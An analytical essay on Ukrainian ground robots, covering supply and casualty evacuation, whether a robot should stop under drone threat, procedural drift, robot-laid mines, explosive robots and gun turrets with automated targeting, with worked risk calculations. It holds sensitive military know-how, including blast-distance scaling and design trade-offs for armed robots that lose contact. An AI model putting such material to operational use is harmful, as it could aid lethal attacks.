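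Ukrainian units are also finding ways to avoid the slow approach. Tucha (2026) reports in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that NC13 has begun using bomber drones to drop explosive robots near their targets. A robot driving at 10 km/h takes an hour to cover 10 km, while an aircraft flying at 50 km/h would carry it there in 12 minutes. The shorter trip gives Russian drones less time to find the robot, but it also gives the unit less time to discover that the target building is empty or has friendly soldiers inside.

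### When stopping is dangerous

A robot in the kill zone is still in danger after it stops, because most of the danger comes from outside. Stopping is otherwise the usual safe response for a machine on the ground. A factory robot stops when someone opens its cage, and a driverless car pulls over when its sensors fail. In both cases the danger comes mainly from the machine's own movement.

In March 2026, Indyukhova watched a supply robot called Dream attempt a run that should have taken two hours. Its pilot was 40 kilometres away, and a reconnaissance drone was overhead. Halfway there, the robot had to stop because someone had sighted a Russian combat drone. About an hour later, Dream came under attack and its cargo caught fire. The commander thought mechanics could probably repair the robot, and the night's other deliveries got through.

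The stop lasted about as long as the rest of the drive would have taken. It was not necessarily a mistake, since a moving robot is easier to spot and Dream might have been hit within minutes. The Russian military television channel Zvezda describes the opposite outcome in *Наземный робот морпехов продолжил путь с грузом после атаки FPV-дрона* (2026). A supply robot near Dobropillia had driven about ten kilometres when a Ukrainian FPV drone just missed it. Fragments damaged the cargo, but the robot kept going and delivered it. Zvezda has little reason to show robots that kept going and were destroyed, and two anecdotes are not enough to show which choice is better.

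Whether stopping is safer than driving on probably depends on how long the stop lasts and where it happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that driving on past a nearby drone carries a 40 percent risk of losing the robot, while hiding under trees carries a 5 percent risk for every ten minutes. Hiding is then safer if the drone leaves within about 100 minutes. On an open road, where the risk of waiting might be 20 percent for every ten minutes, stopping is safer only if the drone leaves within about 23 minutes.

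A stationary robot is also easier for artillery to hit, since artillery has trouble with moving targets. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Four ground robots for one evacuation* that Russian artillery and FPV drones have both attacked robots sent to fetch the wounded.

If stopping isn't safe, a designer can't just make the robot halt whenever it loses contact. This strengthens the case for letting software drive, because a robot that finds cover by itself will do better than one that waits in the middle of a field for the link to return. When the link is working, though, automatic decisions help less than one might expect. In the FPV case, removing the 11 seconds spent on deciding and sending raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.2. Doubling the robot's speed to 12 km/h raises it to 2.3 and leaves the operator in charge. Earlier warning or closer cover would also help.

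A crew can also make some of these decisions in advance. Before the robot leaves, the operator could mark the wooded parts of the route as places to stop if contact fails and the open parts as places to keep moving. The robot would then follow a person's judgement while out of contact, but that judgement would not account for a drone that arrived later.

An armed robot can do all this with its gun locked, but shooting at drones is a difficult exception. Ukraine already uses armed robots against FPV drones, including fibre-optic ones, according to TWZ's *Inside the effort to build Ukraine's ground robot arsenal*. A drone 300 metres away arrives in about 11 seconds, which gives a remote operator very little time to find it, aim and hit it. This is a reasonable case for automatic fire, but only against small flying targets, and a mistake could still bring down a friendly drone or send bullets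 towards soldiers behind it.

### Habits that form in quiet periods

The ratio assumes that someone is ready to notice a problem. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that the fighters' orders for the day contained no details of the helicopter flight. The controller in the AWACS, a radar aircraft that directed traffic in the area, did not tell the pilots about it either, so they did not know that friendly helicopters were in the airspace they had come to clear.

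About eight minutes passed between the fighters' first radar contact and the shooting. A short radio call would have been enough to prevent it, so anyone who realised what was happening had far more time than they needed. AWACS controllers had been in radio contact with the helicopters earlier that morning, but they did not intervene.

Scott Snook, an army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, tried in *Friendly Fire* to explain why so many competent people failed together. He calls the process practical drift, meaning that what people do slowly departs from written procedures. The no-fly zone had been in force for almost three years, and helicopter crews had got used to entering it before the fighters had swept it and to staying on a radio frequency that the fighters there did not use. These habits made each unit's work easier and did no harm while the units were loosely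 coupled, meaning that they rarely depended on each other. When fighters met helicopters, the coupling tightened within minutes, and each side relied on rules that the other no longer followed.

Kometer's *Command in Air War* (2005) applies the idea to American air operations more widely. Tasks that an aircrew once did alone now involve several groups of people. He warns that people drift from procedures in slack times and then fail to work together when the system becomes tightly coupled. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, attributes the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Snook's account is a reason to watch how crews actually work, while Leveson and colleagues focus on the people above the crews who should have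 noticed and corrected the drift.

Robot supply runs have some of the conditions for drift. Zinkevych told Liuksikov that logistics means established routes and specific positions, whereas strike missions are always different. The soldiers Indyukhova met near Kupyansk send loaded robots forward every night. Bidochko also cites officers of the 3rd Army Corps as saying that robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent without waiting for approval.

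There is also pressure to save time. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* discusses Snook's theory alongside that of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that constant pressure to be faster and cheaper pushes work towards the limit of what is safe. Ukrainian units earn points for each successful mission, which presumably creates similar pressure.

A shortcut could take hold in the choice of drop-off point. RUSI reports that planners choose a place some distance from the soldiers so that a drone following the robot won't find their position. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots can drive right up to the entrance, which is better for a casualty who can't walk. If supply crews began doing this every night to spare soldiers a walk in the open, it would seem like an improvement until a drone followed a robot in. The two accounts may describe different units with different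 rules, so the difference between them is not evidence of drift.

Heavy losses are the best reason to doubt the comparison with Iraq. In Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, a commander from Khartiia reports that robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupyansk, because of FPV drones and mines. A crew there doesn't have three quiet years to become careless, and will probably lose a robot within days if it uses the same road at the same hour too often. Zinkevych also says that units' requirements for distance and load change every two months, which gives routines little time to settle.

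But crews learn mainly about common dangers from their losses. Suppose a unit loses a robot on 30 percent of its runs, and a shortcut raises this to 32 percent. The unit would need more than 8,000 runs with the shortcut and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In a quieter sector, it would notice the extra losses sooner. Crews also can't learn from losses about an accident that has not happened yet, such as a friendly armed robot shooting at soldiers who have come out to collect their supplies.

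Such an accident is conceivable in the 3rd Assault Brigade because one company, NOVA, handles logistics and evacuation, while NC13 carries out strike missions. Like the helicopters and fighters in 1994, they have different tasks and may develop different habits in the same area. Plans can also change quickly. When Russian soldiers unexpectedly surrendered to NC13's robots in 2025, infantry took over the position within 15 minutes, according to Zinkevych. Anyone controlling an armed robot nearby would have had to learn in that time that the people in the trench were now Ukrainian.

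The change went well, and no public report describes drift causing an accident with a ground robot. One likely reason is that crews and commanders can see much more of each other's work than the pilots of 1994 could. Bidochko describes a shared real-time picture that lets an officer coordinate units directly, and the 3rd Assault Brigade's operations centre has many video feeds. This should make a misplaced robot easier to notice, if someone is watching the right screen.

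The same video could show whether crews are gradually abandoning safe habits. A brigade could sample its supply runs at random and count how often a drone checked the road first, how often the robot stopped at the planned drop-off point, and how often the crew told neighbouring units about a change of route. A steady decline in any of these would be a warning, even in a month without accidents.

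## Supply runs and evacuation of the wounded

Robots sometimes deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded on the same trip. In *Inside Ukraine’s Daring Rescue*, Khomenko describes a Zmiy-500 robot from the Khartiia brigade that delivered supplies and collected a wounded soldier on one 34-kilometre trip. The road and the control link were presumably much the same in both directions. Once the soldier was on board, however, a failure could have killed him, rather than just losing a machine, some cargo and time. Perrow's six tests produce different results for supply and evacuation.

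| Test | Supply run | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Possible until the stores run out | Minutes to days, depending on the wound |
| Order of steps | Crews can swap or combine deliveries | First aid, loading and transfer follow in order |
| Methods | Robot, heavy aerial drone, boat or soldiers on foot | Usually a robot or a stretcher party |
| Slack | Stores and spare robots | Spare robots |
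| Buffers | Whatever soldiers have put aside | Tourniquet, dugout, armoured capsule |
| Substitutes | Another load is as good as the lost one | Another vehicle may take over, but the casualty is irreplaceable |

### What a late delivery costs

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a Khartiia supply run from the workshop to the position. At the launch site, Tarhan, a robot carrying nearly 200 kg of food and ammunition, sat unresponsive on its trailer for about a minute before rolling off. The operator, dozens of kilometres away, then drove it to the position at about 8 km/h. The delay at launch kept the crew there in danger a little longer but hardly mattered to the soldiers waiting for water and cigarettes.

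Crews can also rearrange deliveries. In Koval (2026), *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot battalion, compares the work to a food-delivery app. Software takes and schedules orders, so a lost load can presumably go back in the queue.

A heavy aerial drone can replace a robot, but it carries far less. At 15 kg per flight, roughly what Ukraine's Vampire drones carry, moving a robot's 250 kg load takes 17 flights. Four soldiers who each need 5 kg of food and water a day can get by on two flights a day if they can do without new batteries and building materials. One brigade flies more than 1,500 supply missions a month with heavy drones alone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*. Russian forces send up interceptors when they hear a heavy drone take off, so some of these drones are lost too.

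Supplies stored at the position give soldiers the most time to cope with a missed delivery. In an interview with LB.ua, the deputy commander of the 125th Brigade advises keeping at least five to seven days of water, food, ammunition and medical supplies, and restocking whenever the situation allows. With that much in reserve, soldiers may not notice that a robot failed to arrive.

Troops run short of food and water when their stores are gone and substitute deliveries are too small, as happened in the 14th Brigade near Kupyansk, whose command concealed the shortage. Ukrinform's *Food supply problems* quotes the General Staff as saying that boats and heavy drones were supplying the troops because Russia kept striking the river crossings. In *Soldiers faint from hunger* (Hlamazda, 2026), a soldier's wife said drones came only every 10 to 15 days and brought one or two litres of water, so the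 men drank rainwater. Another wife told RFE/RL that her husband had gone nine days without food.

These are relatives' accounts, but the defence ministry confirmed shortages in four brigades. After the photographs became public, one relative reported four food shipments in 24 hours. If that is right, at least part of the problem was that nobody had given these positions priority. More robots alone would not have solved it, because they also have to cross the river. It is unclear how common such cases are. The military ombudsman said this was only the second complaint of a complete lack of supplies in nearly a year and a half, while a member of parliament called hunger at the front systemic.

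### Deadlines set by a wound

Blood loss is the first of several deadlines a wounded soldier may face. Someone with an injured femoral artery can lose consciousness within a minute and die soon after, as Lukiianchuk, Barg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release*. No robot can arrive that quickly, which is why every Ukrainian soldier carries a tourniquet.

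The tourniquet stops the bleeding but also cuts off the limb's blood supply. Irreversible damage may begin after about three hours, and amputation is almost certain after six, according to a UNITED24 Media report from a frontline surgical team. Limbs can survive longer than three hours, however. Lukiianchuk and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,496 casualties whose tourniquets stayed on for an average of 206 minutes, in which surgeons amputated in only 3.7 percent of cases.

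An evacuation in the 3rd Assault Brigade typically takes about three hours, which is about when permanent damage begins. Even if the robot set off at the moment of injury, the ratio of time available to time needed would be only about one. For a 12-hour evacuation, it would be a quarter. Many soldiers wait far longer. A source quoted by CEPA put the average wait at a week and said some had died waiting despite fluids and pain relief.

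Medical care can loosen the coupling a little. Military guidance recommends loosening or replacing a tourniquet every two to three hours when feasible, but in 2023, when Lukiianchuk and colleagues collected their data, only physicians could do it. Their study compared two treatments for 120 casualties with leg wounds. After adjustment for how ill the casualties were on arrival, the odds of amputation were about a third as high for those who received protective infusions before surgeons released the tourniquet. Without the adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant, and the study did not assign treatments at random. If the effect is real, a hospital can undo some of the harm from a late evacuation.

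When a vehicle fails to reach a casualty, sending people can lead to more casualties. In one case CEPA describes, a Russian drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to a wounded soldier, and later attempts to reach the same soldier injured six more people. When a robot's attempt fails, usually only the machine is lost. Robots therefore loosen the coupling between the casualty and the rescuers, although the casualty still needs treatment just as soon.

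Ground robots also let units make repeated attempts to evacuate the wounded. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground drones travel 56 km to evacuate two wounded Ukrainian soldiers* (2026) describes how the 110th Brigade lost a robot to a mine and immediately sent another, which collected both men but got tangled in obstacles on the way back. The 125th Brigade's deputy commander told LB.ua about a casualty stuck for days behind a hundred metres of open ground. His unit sacrificed one robot as a decoy while another moved in. Infantry shot at the FPV drones attacking the second robot, which carried the man three kilometres to safety.

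Small Wars Journal notes that if a robot breaks down or loses its signal while evacuating a wounded soldier, it leaves the soldier exposed to drones. The soldier may have been safer in the dugout, so a crew has to weigh the risk of the drive against the risk of waiting.

### The Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk

*Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) describes the 25th Airborne Brigade's evacuation of a soldier named Artem, which nearly failed more than once. After about six weeks at his position, Artem was moving to another some 900 metres away when he stepped on a mine and lost a foot. His comrades gave him first aid and took him to a dugout, which allowed the brigade time to plan the evacuation.

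The brigade's commander, known as Burzhui, ruled out driving in to fetch him. The route was 12 kilometres each way, heavily mined and under fire. He could still send a robot or a party on foot, and he chose the robot. The option of going on foot was a kind of slack, but using it would have put several more people in danger.

The Bizon reached Artem, and soldiers loaded him into its capsule. About halfway along the evacuation route, the crew received an order to hide because so many drones were overhead. Nets along both sides of the road made it difficult to turn into the forest, so the robot stopped where it was, and the evacuation had no slack left. The nets were presumably hung to stop drones, but here they kept the robot from taking cover from drones, which is a small case of interactive complexity.

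An FPV drone then hit the stationary robot. The capsule, a designed buffer, worked, but the crew did not know that because they had no contact for 10 to 15 minutes. Burzhui reported that they had probably lost the robot and needed to launch a drone to look. About five minutes later, Artem called him by phone or radio and said he had no new wounds.

The passenger restored contact by calling, and Levytska's account does not indicate that the robot's own link came back. This was possible only because he was conscious and had something to call with. If he had passed out, an aerial drone might have shown the crew that the robot was damaged, but not whether the man inside was alive.

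Soldiers of the neighbouring 68th Jaeger Brigade, which was taking part in the operation, collected Artem and continued the evacuation. Bad weather and tangled netting slowed them, but drivers got him to a stabilisation point. Another unit's people and vehicles provided the slack here. The place where the robot had stopped probably also mattered, since drivers could reach Artem partway back even though Burzhui had ruled out driving to the dugout.

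The operation took about 12 hours. The planned route was 24 kilometres, but the Bizon drove only about 18 if the strike came halfway through the return leg. The mine had already destroyed Artem's right foot, so the fact that doctors amputated it is not evidence that the evacuation took too long. The robot's capsule helped him survive, but everything else that helped was separate from the robot.

### Six lost robots and a 64-kilometre route

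Spare robots made it possible to rescue a soldier who had waited 33 days in a Russian-held settlement. *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025) reports that the First Separate Medical Battalion failed six times to evacuate the soldier and lost six robots, four of which belonged to neighbouring units. The seventh robot, a diesel MAUL built on a quad bike, hit an anti-personnel mine on the way in but kept going on a damaged wheel. A drone later dropped a munition on it, but its armoured capsule protected the soldier.

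If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of success, the battalion would have had a 37 percent chance of getting the wounded man out with its own three robots. Four borrowed robots would have raised that to 66 percent. The one-in-seven figure comes from a single account of a successful rescue, so the true odds may have been worse.

Rivero's article for the Modern War Institute places the wounded soldier 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. But according to the battalion's own statement, reported in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*, 64 kilometres was the total length of the route.

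The battalion's other figures support its version. The mission lasted 5 hours and 58 minutes, and the robot averaged 13 km/h. At that speed, 64 kilometres take just under five hours, which leaves about an hour for loading and halts. A round trip to someone 64 kilometres away would have required averaging more than 21 km/h. The robot also drove 37 kilometres on the damaged wheel, so it must have hit the mine after 27 kilometres. If the routes out and back were equally long, the soldier was 32 kilometres from the start and the mine was five kilometres short of him, which fits the battalion's statement that the robot hit it on the way in.

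The number of attempts is less certain. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a rescue by the same battalion that also covered 64 kilometres in 5 hours and 58 minutes, but it reports 11 attempts, two lost robots and slightly higher speeds. Two missions are very unlikely to match to the minute, so this is probably either the same rescue or another one with some figures copied across. The two lost robots also match the battalion's own losses in the earlier account, which exclude the four its neighbours lost.

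The seventh robot arrived 33 days after someone applied the soldier's tourniquet. The deadline for saving the limb had probably passed on the first day. Infection, thirst or capture could still have killed him, but not necessarily within hours, so there was time for repeated attempts. An evacuation can therefore become more loosely coupled as time passes, but only for those who survive the early deadlines, and nobody reports how many do not.

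### How much now depends on robots

Ground robots carry most supplies in some places. Rivero puts the share at 80 percent in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 percent around Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, and Bidochko reports up to 90 percent in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. It is unclear whether these are shares of weight or of trips. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. At 250 kg per load, 300 tons is 1,200 loads a month, or 40 a day.

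In November 2025, the brigade's ground-robot commander told Kyiv Post that his robots carried about ten tons a week to forward positions and up to 370 tons a month across the brigade. Most of the weight may therefore travel between points further back, where a late load is easier to replace.

In Militarnyi's *Some Ukrainian Brigades Already Transferred Frontline Logistics to Drones*, NC13's commander, Zinkevych, says that ground robots handled 80 percent of the brigade's logistics in July and August, but that mud and a shortage of robots had since cut this to 50 percent. If the total stayed the same, other carriers had to move two and a half times as much, going from 20 percent of the load to 50. At the brigade's maximum of 40 tons a week, the extra 12 tons would take about 800 heavy-drone flights.

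But the same percentages could mean that nothing replaced the missing robots. If the other carriers had delivered as much as before and the robots had delivered only a quarter of their earlier amount, the robots' share would also have been 50 percent, and the soldiers would have received 40 percent of their usual supplies. Militarnyi reports that ground robots and heavy drones together fully met the brigade's needs, which supports the first reading.

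The defence ministry wants robotic systems to take over all frontline logistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026). If those systems include aerial drones, units would keep their main substitute for ground robots. But a plan limited to ground robots could leave units without the crews and aircraft they would need in a muddy autumn. Older methods are a poor fallback because vehicles can get no closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions, Kyiv Independent reports, and some positions take three days to reach on foot.

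Dependence on robots is even greater for evacuation than for supply. The 3rd Assault Brigade evacuated about 80 percent of its wounded by robot in November 2025, and by September 2026 it used robots for all battlefield evacuations, according to Bidochko. But evacuations are few. Kabachynskyi put them at dozens a month nationally in early 2026, out of more than 7,000 missions, so keeping a few robots in reserve for the wounded would take little away from supply.

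### When does a position run out?

Suppose a position has just received two days of supplies. Its crew sends one robot at a time, and each trip takes 12 hours, so the crew has four chances to deliver more before the supplies run out. If each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is p⁴.

Near Kupyansk, supply robots last only three or four missions, so units lose one on about 30 percent of runs. In other sectors, a robot lasts around 15 to 20 missions, a Khartiia commander told Business Insider, according to NV (2026). That is a loss rate of about 6 percent. Losses are only a rough guide to failed deliveries, since some robots deliver before a drone hits them and others turn back undamaged. If 30 percent of deliveries fail, the position has a 0.8 percent chance of running out before the next delivery.

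This risk recurs after every delivery. If the crew keeps sending robots for 30 days and each success refills the stores to two days' worth, there is a 28 percent chance of at least one shortage. The crew could also lose 18 robots, more than most units can spare for one position. With p at 6 percent, the monthly chance of a shortage is about one in 1,400.

Failures may instead come together, because mud, jamming or a blocked road can stop every robot at once. If there is a 10 percent chance after each delivery that something blocks all runs for the next two days, and each run otherwise fails 22 percent of the time, the average failure rate is still about 30 percent. A unit that recorded only the average would see no difference. But the chance of running out is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁴, or about 10 percent, more than twelve times as high.

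| Arrangement | Chance of running out, independent failures | Chance of running out, failures together |
|---|---|---|
| Two days of stores, one robot per run | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Two days of stores, two robots per run | 0.007% | 10.0% |
| Six days of stores, one robot per run | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |

Doubling the number of robots almost eliminates the risk if they fail independently, but hardly changes it if they fail together. Larger stores help in both cases because they outlast the two-day blockage, which supports the advice to keep five to seven days in reserve. If the blockage lasted a week, the six-day stores would run out too, and the risk would return to 10 percent. Soldiers would then need a carrier that can operate despite the cause of the blockage, such as an aerial drone if the cause is mud.

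A well-stocked position can live off its stores during a two-day blockage with little difficulty. Evacuation has no such buffer, and a soldier with a tourniquet could lose a leg during the same delay.

### Finding, repairing and recovering robots

When robots run short, units reassign robots from other tasks. NV reports that one commander is converting robots with machine guns into supply carriers. He said that, as a result, his unit could no longer carry out some fire-support missions. Another unit can make the same conversion in about two hours, according to NV.

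Lost robots can take months to replace. Zinkevych told Liuksikov that most robots take four to eight months to get from the manufacturer through the state's warehouses to a combat unit. An Azov company described by Militarnyi loses more than ten a month to Russian drones, so it would lose 40 to 80 before a newly shipped robot arrived. Units can get some robots faster through the online marketplace or from charities. Pavlov said in April 2026 that the state had bought 15,000 robots the year before and had none left in stock.

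Repair is therefore important. Khartiia's workshop operates around the clock, according to Frontliner, and its technicians also adapt new robots before their first mission. Pavlov says every combat unit needs such a workshop, with radio technicians and network engineers as well as welders, but nobody in Ukraine systematically trains engineers for the military. Rivero suggests mobile repair vehicles, which cost about $36,000 and let two technicians work near the front for two days with a 3D printer and welding gear.

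The variety of models makes repairs harder. Zinkevych calls the mix a "zoo", with different batteries, motors and wheels for different seasons and jobs. A unit with ten broken robots of the same model can strip three for parts to repair the other seven, but if all ten are different models, it may not be able to repair any.

Disabled robots have to be recovered before a workshop can repair them. In *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline*, Litnarovych describes footage published by the 25th Brigade of its soldiers recovering disabled robots near Pokrovsk. The brigade said robots were expensive and still had missions to complete. But robots often break down on routes in the kill zone, so recovering one can expose people to the danger it was meant to spare them.

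Sending a second robot to tow the first avoids this but risks losing both. If the two are worth the same, a tow is worthwhile on average only if the chance of recovering the first exceeds the chance of losing the second. Near Kupyansk, where about 30 percent of runs end in a loss, a tow would need to succeed more than 30 percent of the time, or more than 60 percent if repairs would cost half the robot's value. A long wait for replacements lowers that threshold because it makes a damaged robot worth more than its price.

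Sending soldiers is much harder to justify. The 125th Brigade's deputy commander said his unit would accept losing several machines to evacuate one person, whatever the machines cost. By the same reasoning, nobody should walk into the kill zone to recover an empty robot, though going in might be justified if the stranded robot has a casualty inside.

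## Robots that lay mines, carry explosives or fire

A supply robot does harm mostly by failing to arrive, but an armed robot can also do harm by working as designed at the wrong moment. A person can prevent that only up to the last human decision, which can come months or less than a second before anyone gets hurt.

| Use | Last human decision | Time from decision to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Laying mines | To arm the mine and leave it | Minutes to years |
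| Firing without approval | To switch on automatic fire | Seconds to days |
| Firing with approval | To approve the shot | About a second |
| Carrying explosives | To send the detonation command | Under a second |

No public evidence shows that either army has a ground robot in regular service that fires at people without approval.

### Mines after the robot has left

Ukrainian ground robots lay and clear mines, according to Rivero's article for the Modern War Institute. While a robot is driving out to lay a mine, the crew can stop it, bring it back or pick another spot, as on a supply run. Once the fuse arms and the robot leaves, the mine operates without the crew's control. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, groups mines with toasters and old thermostats as "automatic" systems, which respond to a simple threshold. For an anti-tank mine the threshold is usually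 weight, so a Russian truck, a Ukrainian truck a month later or a farmer's tractor after the war could all set it off.

There are no public figures on how long mines laid by robots in Ukraine stay live. The TM-62, a common Soviet-designed anti-tank mine, has no timer to disarm it in its usual form, so it can stay dangerous for years. This leaves plenty of time to remove it if people know where it is, but drivers who are unaware of it get no warning.

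Jamming can cause harm long after it ends. If a robot that has lost satellite positioning misjudges the distance it has travelled by 5 percent, a mine it lays after one kilometre is 50 metres from its mark on the map. A clearance team that trusts the map may search the wrong stretch of road. The robot's crew can reduce the error by checking its position against video from a drone overhead.

When a robot clears mines, the last human decision, whether people may cross, comes after the robot has finished. Rivero reports that the Zmiy demining robot costs roughly $20,000, clears 7,000 square metres a day and can keep up with an infantry assault at 4 km/h. The daily area and the speed probably describe different kinds of work. Assuming the Zmiy clears a strip 1.5 metres wide, it would cover 7,000 square metres in about 70 minutes at 4 km/h. Spread over an eight-hour day, the same area implies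 a speed of less than 0.6 km/h.

The slower pace leaves time for a second pass. If each pass finds 90 percent of the mines, independently of the other, two passes together find 99 percent. Soldiers who follow a robot through a minefield during an assault can't wait for the second pass, so the clearing is tightly coupled to their advance, and a missed mine may injure one of them within seconds.

### Driving a bomb to its target

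Explosive robots vary greatly in size. The smallest carry 5 to 6 kg and cost up to $5,000, according to *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*, NV's interview with Yurii Poritskyi, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid. NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike-robot unit, uses four-wheeled "Hyenas" that carry 20 kg, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Lowy Institute describes a robot that carried 12 TM-62 mines, or roughly 90 kg of explosive, to a building where Russian troops were sheltering. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots, according to 24 Канал. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kg to their shelter.

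The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the charge:

R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

A 300 kg charge is 60 times as heavy as a 5 kg one, but its blast reaches about four times as far. An operator who can safely detonate a robot carrying the smaller charge 50 metres from friendly soldiers would therefore need almost 200 metres for the larger one.

The operator drives the robot by video, often with help from an aerial drone, and sends a separate command to detonate. Until then, the crew can wait, turn back or accept a surrender. In July 2025, Russian soldiers surrendered to the 3rd Assault Brigade as a robot approached their ruined dugout. According to the brigade's post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t*, FPV drones and explosive robots had attacked the position first. If the next robot had carried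 a timer or a contact fuse, the surrender might have come too late. The Lowy Institute calls the surrender of three Russians near Lyman in January 2026 probably the first to a ground robot, but the brigade had published its claim six months earlier.

The radio link is most likely to fail near the target, where Russian jammers are closest. Neither units nor manufacturers appear to have published what a robot carrying explosives does if it loses contact there. If it stops with its charge armed, the crew may regain control, but Russian soldiers may reach it first. If it drives back, it brings a live bomb towards the crew. If it detonates on a timer, it might still destroy the target, but nobody could check who was standing next to it. The safest design would disarm the charge after a set time without contact, but more attacks would fail. A robot controlled through a fibre-optic cable would face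 this problem only if the cable broke.

The type of target also matters. NC13 once had a trailer with three bombs towed onto a bridge that Russian forces used for supplies, and then blew it up. A bridge doesn't move or surrender, so the crew would have lost little by deciding in advance when to detonate the bombs, provided no civilians used the bridge.

24 Канал describes a tactic called Griffon, in which heavy drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then drive to their targets autonomously. However, John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Defense One in early 2026 that he did not think autonomous ground navigation was reliable yet. It is also unclear who orders the explosion. If the crew sets it before the drop and the robot lands three kilometres from its target, the last human decision comes at least 18 minutes before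 the blast instead of a second before.

### From first sighting to trigger

A gun robot has to detect something, recognise it as a target, aim, get permission and fire. The best-documented example is DevDroid's Droid TW, which carries a machine gun. Its system has one mode that alerts the operator to any movement and another that looks for people, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. The day camera detects people at up to 1,000 metres and the thermal camera at 600 to 700 metres. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* gives longer ranges, 1,500 metres by day and 1,000 metres by night, perhaps because its figures include vehicles.

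The software also does much of the aiming. Additional equipment lets the Droid TW detect, recognise and track targets autonomously, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025). The EurAsian Times reports that a DevDroid turret also measures the distance, works out where the bullets will fall and keeps the gun on a moving person. The operator then gives the command to fire. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Introduces Upgraded Burya 2.0 Robotic Turret* describes a competing turret that combines automatic ballistic calculations with a remote trigger.

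In these Ukrainian systems, software can therefore handle everything except authorizing and firing the shot. Poritskyi told NV that armed robots typically wait in one place for two or three days while the turret sweeps its sector. The operator doesn't have to watch continuously because the system raises an alert. The Security Service of Ukraine documented a case in which three Russian soldiers appeared on a road that a robot was covering. The operator identified them and opened fire, killing one and pinning another down for half an hour until an FPV drone arrived.

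An error rate that is acceptable for alerting an operator can be far too high for firing automatically. Suppose a turret misidentifies an animal or a moving branch as a person once an hour. If it only sends alerts, the operator has to dismiss 72 false alarms over three days, which is tiresome but harmless. If it fired ten rounds each time, it would use up a load of 480 rounds in two days on false alarms alone.

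Some robots fire at targets that neither the robot nor its operator can see. dev.ua's *Frontline Robotics and BUREVII combined the Burya turret and the ARDAL NRC* describes a tracked robot with an Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher that fires by coordinates. The turret can store 256 targets and is accurate to about three metres at two kilometres, according to United24 Media. The person who approves the shot depends on whoever supplied the coordinates. If a drone crew misidentifies a trench, the robot will hit the wrong people even if its aim is accurate. The makers also advertise autonomous modes, but these do not necessarily allow the robot to fire without human approval.

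Much less is known about Russian gun robots. TechRadar cites reports that Russia has 32 types of ground robot and uses at least 20 in combat, with no confirmed number of assault robots. No good public evidence shows which steps the gun robots automate. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate count since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts presumably use different definitions, and a total of hits does not show how many robots were armed.

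### What units say their robots have done

Ukrainian forces use robots for sustained fire because a machine gun outside a prepared position attracts return fire. They would rather expose a robot to that fire than a soldier, according to Jack Watling, the RUSI analyst whose work Defense One summarises.

The Khartiia brigade of the National Guard made the first prominent claim of an assault without infantry. On 20 December 2024 its spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said that dozens of robotic and uncrewed systems had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv (The Kyiv Independent, *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*). The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) relayed the claim the same day. According to SOFX, the ground robots also cleared paths and laid mines.

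In The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), officers described an assault with about 30 air and ground drones, each with its own pilot, and slightly under 100 people, or about three per machine. They rehearsed three times. Planners feared that an early Russian strike could set off the explosive robots and destroy the whole force. That would have been a tightly coupled failure, even though the machines were supposed to be expendable. One robot got stuck in mud, but the crew later recovered it. The assault began without infantry, but infantry later occupied the position.

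The Wall Street Journal, cited by 404 Media, counted 50 aerial drones besides the ground robots and watched Ukrainian footage of Russian FPV drones diving at them. The two accounts give different numbers, but both describe a large human operation with robots in front. A US Army assessment in June 2025 advised pairing ground robots with aerial drones, according to War on the Rocks.

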